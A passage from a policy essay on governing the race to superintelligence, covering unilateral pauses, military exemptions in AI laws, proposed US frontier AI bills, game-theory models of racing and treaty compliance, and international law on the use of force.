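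When only one company pauses, L is its lead over the next company, which may be tiny. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model's goals match what people intend). *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's competitors are close behind it and its own smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The extra weeks may still make Anthropic's own model safer, which the forecast does not measure.

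The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Rivals might speed up if investors and researchers left the paused country for theirs, or slow down if they have been building on the leader's work. *America First*, an essay about American action without a global agreement, suggests measuring what share of each foreign release is "downstream" of what American models can publicly do. If the share is large, American restraint could slow everyone, and might be nearly as effective as a global agreement and much quicker to arrange. The essay presents this as speculation without much evidence.

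It also describes a scenario in which American companies publish new capabilities more slowly but still develop them internally, which would preserve their lead. The delay might slow foreign imitators but would do nothing about a model that escapes from the laboratory before release. A foreign government would also have good reason to worry about a rival that kept its best models secret.

Most proposed safety laws, however, would not pause AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means working hard to catch up in chip production, where it is far behind, and competing in applications, where its strength in manufacturing and infrastructure gives it the best chance. If that is right, a few weeks of testing before each American release would hardly change the outcome. The fear of being overtaken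 is therefore a poor argument against such tests, though it is a good one against a long unilateral ban.

Another reply is to extend the lead, L. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China to give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. A longer lead allows a longer pause, but it also brings the leader closer to the decisive advantage that its rivals fear, and they have no way of knowing whether it would spend the time on safety.

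### The projects that AI laws leave out

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates many others, but Article 2 exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work. A defence ministry could therefore commission a private company to build a system for planning cyberattacks, and neither would have to meet the Act's requirements for it.

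The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the company also sold the system to hospitals, it would have to comply with the Act. The gap exists partly because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. Each member state could regulate its own armed forces, but other countries can't count on them to do so.

China's interim measures have a similar effect, though they don't mention the army. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover a military laboratory, which offers no public service.

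California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to a press release from its sponsor, Sen. Scott Wiener (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*). The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. California had little choice, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal agencies. Congress can regulate them, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion in nearly the same words.

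These exemptions would matter much more if a government built its own models. When armed forces buy their most capable models from private companies, as the Pentagon does, the developer still has to follow the civilian rules for the model it sells to everyone else.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes a Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Under the bill, the options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence would even include nationalisation. Nationalisation might give officials better control of an AI project, but it could also move the project into the part of the state that AI laws usually exempt, where other governments would find it hardest to monitor.

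The HALO Act, described in a June press release from Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), would make a named human commander responsible for any use of force with autonomous weapons and require reviews before the Defense Department develops or fields them. Schiff was already drafting such rules in March, during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over the government's access to the company's models. The act is about weapons, so it would probably do little about a superintelligence that broke into another country's networks.

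A treaty can have the same hole. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, leaves out national defence.

### Rules that a government can drop

In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order with just a signature on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

Fear of falling behind can also keep a government from adopting a rule. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026 but postponed it. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he said, adding that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews of new models, but the order Trump eventually issued made them voluntary.

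Six months later the administration had moved far in the other direction. According to Hashim and colleagues, its approach in December in effect required companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A foreign government watching this would learn that American policy can tighten or loosen quickly.

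Laws passed by a legislature are harder to undo, but a frightened government may ignore them without repealing them. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without the court warrants that a 1978 law required, and the public found out four years later.

A government can leave or break a treaty, just as it can repeal or break its own laws. But a government that repeals its own law answers to its own voters, while one that leaves a treaty must usually give the other parties months of notice, so they have time to prepare. If it cheats instead, the other parties have a promise to hold it to and may also have inspectors to catch it.

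### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who tests the models and how much the government can demand.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who tests models | Main powers |
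|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licence that each advanced model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

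All three could reduce the harm that reaches other countries, because American companies have most of the strongest models. The SAFE AI Act would probably reduce it the most, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally. MONITOR requires approval only before release, and a dangerous model might already have escaped by then.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. If the United States slowed its companies this way and other countries did not do the same, its rivals would catch up. Most of the bill's measures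 would also take 18 months to start, while MIRI expects that a Chinese company would catch up with a paused America in six.

None of the three could do much about a foreign government's project. FRONTIER might cover foreign companies that sell in America, if the revised bill keeps the July wording. It would then apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about a ninth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. The July text let officials raise this threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train equally dangerous models with less compute, and the law would not cover some of those models.

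The military exemption would mostly survive as well. The July text of FRONTIER includes it explicitly, and even without it, a regulator in the Commerce Department would have little power over the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The regulator could still test a commercial model before the Pentagon bought it.

The bills would be more durable than the administration's current practice. MONITOR would write that practice into statute, so ending it would take an act of Congress. But the bills would allow the government to block a model, not require it to. According to Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of FRONTIER set penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and let a developer demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an emergency order. Foreign governments would have no say if the Secretary decided not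 to issue an order because of worries about China.

Irwin also reported on a much simpler proposal, by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, to ban superintelligence. The ban would do more than the other proposals to stop American companies from building it. Without similar bans elsewhere, it would also give foreign rivals the best chance to catch up.

### What a first mover can achieve

When one country has acted alone, others have sometimes followed. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention banning them opened for signature in 1972. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals.

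Both precedents make the idea look a little better than it is. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which the United States thought it could do without because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union then joined the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it. A leader who believed that superintelligence would determine who dominates the world would find it much harder to be the first to give it up.

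AI rules have spread most easily when they place little burden on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, even though the US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Federal drafters have also borrowed from state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares one federal draft with the laws of California and New York and lists a few differences in how they define developers and catastrophes. Publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a company and gives China no advantage, so support for it is weak evidence that other countries would copy a halt in AI development.

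Domestic regulation also trains the officials a treaty would need. A press release from Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Officials who have never measured this automation in an American laboratory would struggle to negotiate a limit on it, and would find it even harder to check whether a Chinese laboratory was complying.

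### Why a treaty still needs domestic law

A country can do more to protect itself with its own laws if it has frontier developers. The United States could substantially lower the risk that an American company loses control of its AI by requiring tests, better containment and secure storage of weights. These requirements could also make theft by foreign spies less likely. Kenya has no frontier developers, so even the strictest AI law in the world would barely reduce its exposure to these risks.

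No country can stop another government's AGI project by passing its own laws. The United States could forbid its armed forces to attack other countries with superintelligence, and that would have some value, but those countries would have to trust it to comply. To address both dangers, governments need promises from each other and some way of checking that they are kept.

Verifying a treaty also depends on domestic law. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons keep national accounts of their nuclear material, and international inspectors compare those accounts with what they find. An AGI treaty would need similar records of chips and large training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies partly on mandatory reporting and domestic police to locate existing chips. Without a law requiring owners to report their chips, a government could sign the treaty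 in good faith and not know whether it was complying.

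## When limits are in a state's own interest

A government is likely to keep a promise to limit its work on superintelligence if keeping it serves the country better than breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out when this is true. The models are very simple and their numbers are mostly guesses, but they show which facts matter most.

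### Two games for the same race

People who think an AI treaty is hopeless often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game at RAND in 1950, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Whatever one suspect does, the other does better by betraying him, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

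The more hopeful comparison is the stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too, but settles for a hare if the other seems unreliable.

An AI race can be either game, depending on how dangerous it is. As an illustration, suppose two equally strong countries agree to hold back, which is worth 0 to each. Winning a race to superintelligence is worth 100, losing it is worth −100, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each country. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is 5%, whether one country races or both do.

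A country that races alone can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Its rival can expect 0.95 × (−100) − 50 = −145. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves −50 each. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| 5% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −145, 45 |
| **A races** | 45, −145 | −50, −50 |

If B holds back, A gets 45 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −50 by racing and −145 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way, so the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

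Now raise the risk to 15% and leave everything else alone:

| 15% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −235, −65 |
| **A races** | −65, −235 | −150, −150 |

Neither country wants to race any more if the other holds back, but each still does better by racing if it thinks the other is racing. This makes the situation a stag hunt, in which either mutual restraint or a race is stable if both countries expect it.

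How much trust does restraint need? If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A should hold back too when

−235(1 − p) > −65p − 150(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 57%. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, the same calculation gives 23%. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point in words: restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained as well.

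### When cheating pays

So far nobody has been checking. Suppose the two countries sign a treaty, and a country that cheats and is caught before it finishes the forbidden system gets a payoff of −50, which accounts for the wasted money, the embarrassment and any penalties.

Let r be the chance that the secret project ends in catastrophe. If nobody catches the cheat, cheating is worth

100(1 − r) − 1,000r = 100 − 1,100r.

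At r = 5% this is 45, as before. If the others catch the cheat in time with probability q, cheating is worth

45(1 − q) − 50q = 45 − 95q,

which is negative when q is above 45/95, or about 47%. Inspectors who catch slightly under half of all cheats in time would be enough. At higher risks they can be worse still at their job, and once r passes 1/11, or about 9%, cheating doesn't pay even if nobody is looking.

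| Chance of catastrophe, as the cheat sees it | Value of undetected cheating | Detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 67% |
| 1% | 89 | 64% |
| 5% | 45 | 47% |
| 8% | 12 | 19% |
| 10% | −10 | none |

The risk in the table is the leaders' own estimate, and leaders may disagree. If one government puts the risk at 10% and another at 1%, the first has no wish to cheat, but the second will be deterred only if it faces a 64% chance of getting caught. Inspections therefore have to be good enough to deter the least worried government. The more worried government also has to know that they are good enough, or it may conclude that the other is cheating and start racing too.

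Persuasion can partly replace inspection. If evidence raised the relaxed government's estimate of the risk from 1% to 5%, the chance of detection needed to keep it compliant would fall from 64% to 47%. But governments have reasons to misstate their beliefs, and one that plans to cheat would want its rivals to think it greatly fears superintelligence.

Experts are divided over whether the risk reaches about the level that matters here. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Those answers concern AI in general rather than one secret project, so they should not be applied directly to the table. But they suggest that well-informed governments could estimate the risk at above or below 9%.

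### How competition raises the risk

The tables treat the chance of catastrophe as fixed, but racers can raise it by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care they would give up.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

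If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each settles on

s = μ / (e × n),

or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less care. A larger μ means more care, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

What the teams know also matters. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

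| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities increases the risk here, because two teams that can see they are closely matched will each give up some safety to get ahead. If two fully informed teams halve their enmity, the risk drops from 42% to 23%. Extra teams increase the risk in most cases, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that situation, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

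The finding about information doesn't necessarily count against treaties, even though inspectors would tell each country how far ahead the other is. The teams in this model choose only once and can't make agreements, so they can use what they know to compete but have no agreement to check for cheating.

### Can racing defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and draws three conclusions.

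The first is a risk of war. If superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it is finished. America could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or thought it would win the race itself. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. And if China thinks it can win, the race is too close for America to spend time on safety. Spying makes this worse, because China keeps up with little effort if its spies succeed and has more reason to use force if they fail.

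They also argue that if the racers' premises are true, loss of control is more likely. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too fast for anyone else to keep up, and engineers would then have the least time to check whether their methods of control still work.

Finally, they conclude that an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Whoever commands a system that can overpower foreign armies can probably overpower Congress and the courts too.

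If all this is right, each country prefers mutual restraint to winning, and needs only some assurance that the other will hold back too. In the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps those last two numbers.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That threshold is far below the 57% in the example above only because they put such a high value on mutual restraint.

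They also describe the opposite case, in which a state would race without a treaty. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will race, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. If a treaty cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, they would choose not to race.

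The argument is strongest against people who expect AI to give one state a decisive advantage, and much weaker against those who want better AI for ordinary economic reasons and expect no sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman also go too far when they suggest that a treaty might hardly need enforcement because rational states would have no motive to cheat. A rational state that puts the risk at 1% may have a strong motive to cheat.

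The legal commentators Martin and Kelly (2026) have since reached a similar view of the American–Chinese race. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models.

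### Leaders and followers

The United States and China are not equally strong, and a deal that suits the leader may not suit the country behind it. Roussel and colleagues include this gap in a model where each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work safe. They ask how bad a catastrophe has to be, measured against the value of winning, before both states prefer to pause. Each state will pause alongside the other if

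C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where winning is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes all). The symbol σ measures uncertainty about who could build superintelligence and whether anyone can. P is the chance that the rival wins if both states follow the same policy, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72.

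If two hostile, well-informed rivals (W = 1, σ = 0.1) are level, P is one half, and both will accept a mutual pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Neither will pause while the other races unless a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values the states are in a stag hunt, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to.

If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it needs almost no fear of catastrophe to accept a mutual pause, because it expects to win afterwards. The follower's threshold for accepting one rises to about 3.1, because skipping safety is its best chance of getting ahead. At some levels of fear, the leader would pause and the follower would race past it.

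The follower's reluctance is also a practical problem. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

One answer is to offer the follower something in return for stopping its own research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

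In this model, two states do research over many periods. Each discovery brings everyday benefits, and any discovery might produce transformative AI, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the leader gives the other state one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

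The bargain works only if the follower is the right distance behind the leader. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, that distance is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the follower thinks it can win and prefers to race. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the follower enough to share anything. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the prize for transformative AI is large and the everyday benefits of AI are moderate. If those benefits are small, a distant follower gives up, and if they are very large, there is a race whatever the gap.

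Paying the follower in cash often fails in cases where sharing technology works. While the follower holds back from development, the leader's advantage grows until it can stop paying without fear of a race. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to threaten to race again.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals only makes the race more dangerous, but states that interact repeatedly can use that knowledge to punish a broken promise by resuming the race. Stafford and Trager find that some bargains survive even when the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research.

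Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a few years objected to giving up that option for nothing, and the final text guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits the model quite well, but some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons later. An AI leader that shared its discoveries could have the same problem, since general research is useful for nearly everything.

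A more serious weakness is that this bargain lets the leader continue its research until it reaches transformative AI. Having no close competitor probably makes an accident less likely, but the leader could still lose control of its system or use it against the country that held back. To answer Salib's objection, the bargain would need to give the follower a share in the final system or limit the leader too.

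### How far to trust the models

In most of these games, each state chooses only once, but real governments can change course every month. Repeated choices normally make cooperation easier, because a government that expects to deal with its rival for decades has more to lose by cheating today. AGI may be different, since the country that gets it first might not need to worry about punishment afterwards.

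Abraham and colleagues model this problem. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Let A be the value of getting AGI first, B the value of getting it second, c the shared cost of the dangers that acceleration brings, and x the chance that a careful country still beats an accelerating one. If they choose only once, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

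The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If it is 30 and the shared cost is 20, both countries accelerate. Now suppose the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and once either accelerates, both do so in every later round. A country that cheats then gets only one round's head start. Suppose also that in each round before AGI arrives, each country earns 1 more if both are careful than if both accelerate, and a lone accelerator earns 2 more. With these made-up numbers, restraint holds if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next round but fails if the chance is 90%.

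An agreement is easier to keep while AGI still seems some way off. It is also easier to keep if countries can notice cheating and respond to it faster.

The models also treat each state as a single actor with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians face an election every few years, which may lead them to make different choices than they would if they were planning for the country's long-term interests. Companies have their own reasons to race. And a ruler who expects to command the superintelligence personally may value the prize far more than the citizens do. If the prize is worth 300 to such a ruler instead of 100, secret cheating is worthwhile until the risk of catastrophe reaches 23%, rather than 9%.

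Nobody knows the payoffs either. The 9% threshold falls to about 1% if catastrophe counts as −10,000, because it would kill everyone and prevent all future generations, and rises to 33% if it counts as −200. A government could justify almost any policy by choosing suitable numbers, and its rivals can't see which ones it is using.

States would be less tempted to cheat if superintelligence gave no lasting advantage, perhaps because spies soon copied it or nuclear weapons still deterred its owner. But several of these models assume that someone will eventually gain such an advantage even if everyone cooperates. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country develops AGI, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause only makes the eventual winner's system safe. These are models of slowing down, and a lasting ban would require more of the leader, because it would have to give up an advantage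 it expected to gain.

### The case for racing

A government that doubts the danger and trusts its lead may not want a deal at all. In the illustrative example, suppose that it puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and its chance of winning an open race at w. It prefers the race to a treaty that everyone keeps if

0.99 × (100w − 100(1 − w)) − 10 > 0,

which is true when w is above 55%. At a 5% risk, w has to be above 76%. Only at about 9% would a country certain of winning prefer the treaty.

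An American president could easily believe the odds are better than 55%, given how much of the world's AI computing power the United States has. President Trump, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Many people outside government agree. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that disputes this view, quotes a supporter of racing who writes that "there is no pause button".

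Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. However, signing a declaration requires little of a government, and most of their evidence predates Trump's second term.

The odds of winning a race to superintelligence depend on what the rival does. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race. An American push to get there first could change that, and a country that begins with an 80% chance of winning might find itself in a much closer race. Supporters of racing can answer that a rival is easiest to beat before it has started.

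Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, proposes a middle course in which the United States tries to outcompete China on AI while the two countries work together on its risks. This could suit a government that won't slow down but would gladly trade information about accidents. It would do little to ease a rival's fear of losing the race.

If a government expects to gain more from an open race than from a treaty everyone keeps, better inspections can't persuade it to accept limits. It would have to become more worried about catastrophe, less sure of its lead, or convinced that other countries would penalize it for racing.

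## Promises not to use superintelligence against other countries

A promise not to use superintelligence against other countries is the least demanding commitment to ask of a country that may soon have it. The country could keep its laboratories, its lead and most of the benefits. Getting rivals to believe this promise is much harder than adding it to the one nearly every state has already made not to attack others.

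### What international law already forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against other states. The exceptions are self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. According to the legal website Just Security, the International Court of Justice has applied this rule to every kind of weapon, whatever its technology. A state that used a superintelligence to open another country's dams would therefore break the Charter, just as it would by bombing them. So would a state that threatened to open them unless it was given territory.

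Another rule, against intervention, prohibits a state from coercing another, even without force, over matters the other has the right to decide for itself, such as its political system. Falsifying the count in a foreign election would clearly break this rule. Persuading foreign voters is harder to classify, because states have always tried to influence each other's publics and persuasion is not obviously coercion. Persuasion would be harder to distinguish from coercion if a superintelligence could argue far better than any person.

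Once a war begins, the Geneva Conventions and related rules apply too. Armed forces may attack only military targets. They must spare hospitals and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

Most states and scholars accept that the law on force applies in principle to cyber activities, as O'Meara (2025) notes in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*. They disagree about when a cyber operation becomes force. Australia's test, which the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force* quotes, is whether the operation's "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a traditional military operation. An operation that kills many people or wrecks a power station easily meets that test. The Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium* describes a continuing dispute about whether operations that neither injure nor destroy count as force. For example,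 a state that erased the records of every bank in another country might halt its economy without directly hurting anyone or damaging a building.

An operation that falls short of force may still violate the rule against intervention or the target's sovereignty. But states have not agreed on when a remote operation violates sovereignty, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 20*. They also disagree about when a victim may respond with force. The International Court of Justice has held that only "the most grave" uses of force count as an armed attack, which permits force in self-defence. The United States says any illegal use of force qualifies. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence* calls this position an outlier. ComplexDiscovery reports that by early 2026, 17 NATO members had published views on how international law applies in cyberspace, while nearly half of the alliance had not.

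### What a new ban would add

A treaty could settle some of these disputes. It could ban attacks on targets such as banks, power grids and the systems that control nuclear weapons, even when the attacks cause no physical damage. It could also forbid states from planting hidden access in another country's grid in peacetime, which lawyers might otherwise treat as ordinary spying.

Lawyers have begun some of this work without a treaty. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, helped found the Oxford Process during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group has issued several statements, each with more than 100 signatories, on how international law protects health care, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations. It also plans to address AI. The statements may influence governments but aren't binding.

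The drafters of a new treaty would have to decide what counts as using a superintelligence, including whether a state has used one when its soldiers fire a missile that the system designed. A narrow definition would cover only attacks that the system carries out itself, and would leave out much of what makes superintelligence dangerous. A broad definition would stop an army from fighting with anything that AI had helped to design, which might eventually mean nearly all of its equipment. The drafters could avoid this problem by banning certain kinds of attack, whatever the means, but then the treaty would mostly repeat the UN Charter.

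A government willing to break the UN Charter would probably break a second treaty. Russia was bound by the Charter's ban on the use of force, Article 2(4), when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A ban on using superintelligence against other countries would most help governments that want to avoid a war and need to know what the other side will treat as an attack. A country that fears for its survival would want evidence that the stronger state could not attack it, or would lose more than it gained by attacking.

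### Why power makes a promise hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They call this strategy restraint. It would serve the United States' own interests if avoiding a war is worth more to it than keeping the option of crushing its rivals. The United States made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

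The main obstacle is the "power shift problem". A promise is believable when breaking it would badly hurt the country that made it, but a penalty that hurts today may mean little to a country with superintelligence. A trillion-dollar fine would look small if AI had made the American economy many times larger, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to collect it. Good behaviour by the United States today is also weak evidence of how it would act with superintelligence, because it now has to worry about how others will respond.

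The country's aims could change too, which the paper calls the type shift problem. A president might make the promise sincerely and then lose an election to someone who thinks it was foolish. Or the same president might become more ambitious once domination was within reach.

A simple condition shows how much doubt a rival can tolerate. Let c be what the rival would lose by starting a war now, and V what it would lose if the United States later dominated it. Suppose that the promise is sincere, but that there is a chance p that the American government turns aggressive before it gets the power. The rival prefers to wait only if

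p ≤ c / V.

If war would be a fifth as bad for a rival country as domination, the rival will wait as long as it puts its chance of being dominated at 20% or less. At 25% it will attack, even though the government that made the promise was sincere.

### How doubt can lead to war

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop another from growing stronger. Such wars seem puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer. The usual explanation is that one side misjudges the other's strength or determination, but *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that war can break out even when neither side has misjudged anything.

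His explanation is that power sometimes shifts too far and too fast. The rising state could offer its rival a generous share of whatever they are arguing about, now and in the future. But once it is strong enough to take that share back, it will want to, and no court can stop it. The declining state foresees this and fights while it still has a good chance of winning.

In one version of the model, the two states are dividing territory, and a war would destroy a fraction d of its value. The rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining one attacks when

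Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose superintelligence would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so that Δ is 0.5. Its rival then attacks if war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the formula predicts peace between nuclear powers. The risk is that a government expects preventive action to cause little destruction. It might sabotage a data centre, wrongly believing that the other side won't retaliate.

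Historians have found preventive motives behind many decisions to go to war, according to the political scientist Jack Levy. Researchers disagree about whether AI will produce another case. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and a group led by Zachary Burdette among those who consider it least likely.

Two other political scientists, Debs and Monteiro, qualify this argument, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* in Political Violence at a Glance explains. If everyone could see a military build-up, rivals would threaten to attack before it began, and the state planning it would never start. Preventive wars therefore require some uncertainty about who is building what. AI involves plenty of uncertainty, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what the model inside can do.

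### Four ways to make a promise costly

A private assurance from one diplomat to another costs nothing, so it proves little. Regular talks still have some value, since they let a rival notice if American aims begin to change. To prove more, a government has to put something at risk. Patell and Guest go through four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations:

| Signal | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its promise? | Example |
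|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it gets the money back | A deposit with a third party |

Some of these examples come from research on how states show that they are willing to fight. Showing that they will hold back is harder. To see why, suppose the United States would lose 50 in a preventive war. An aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

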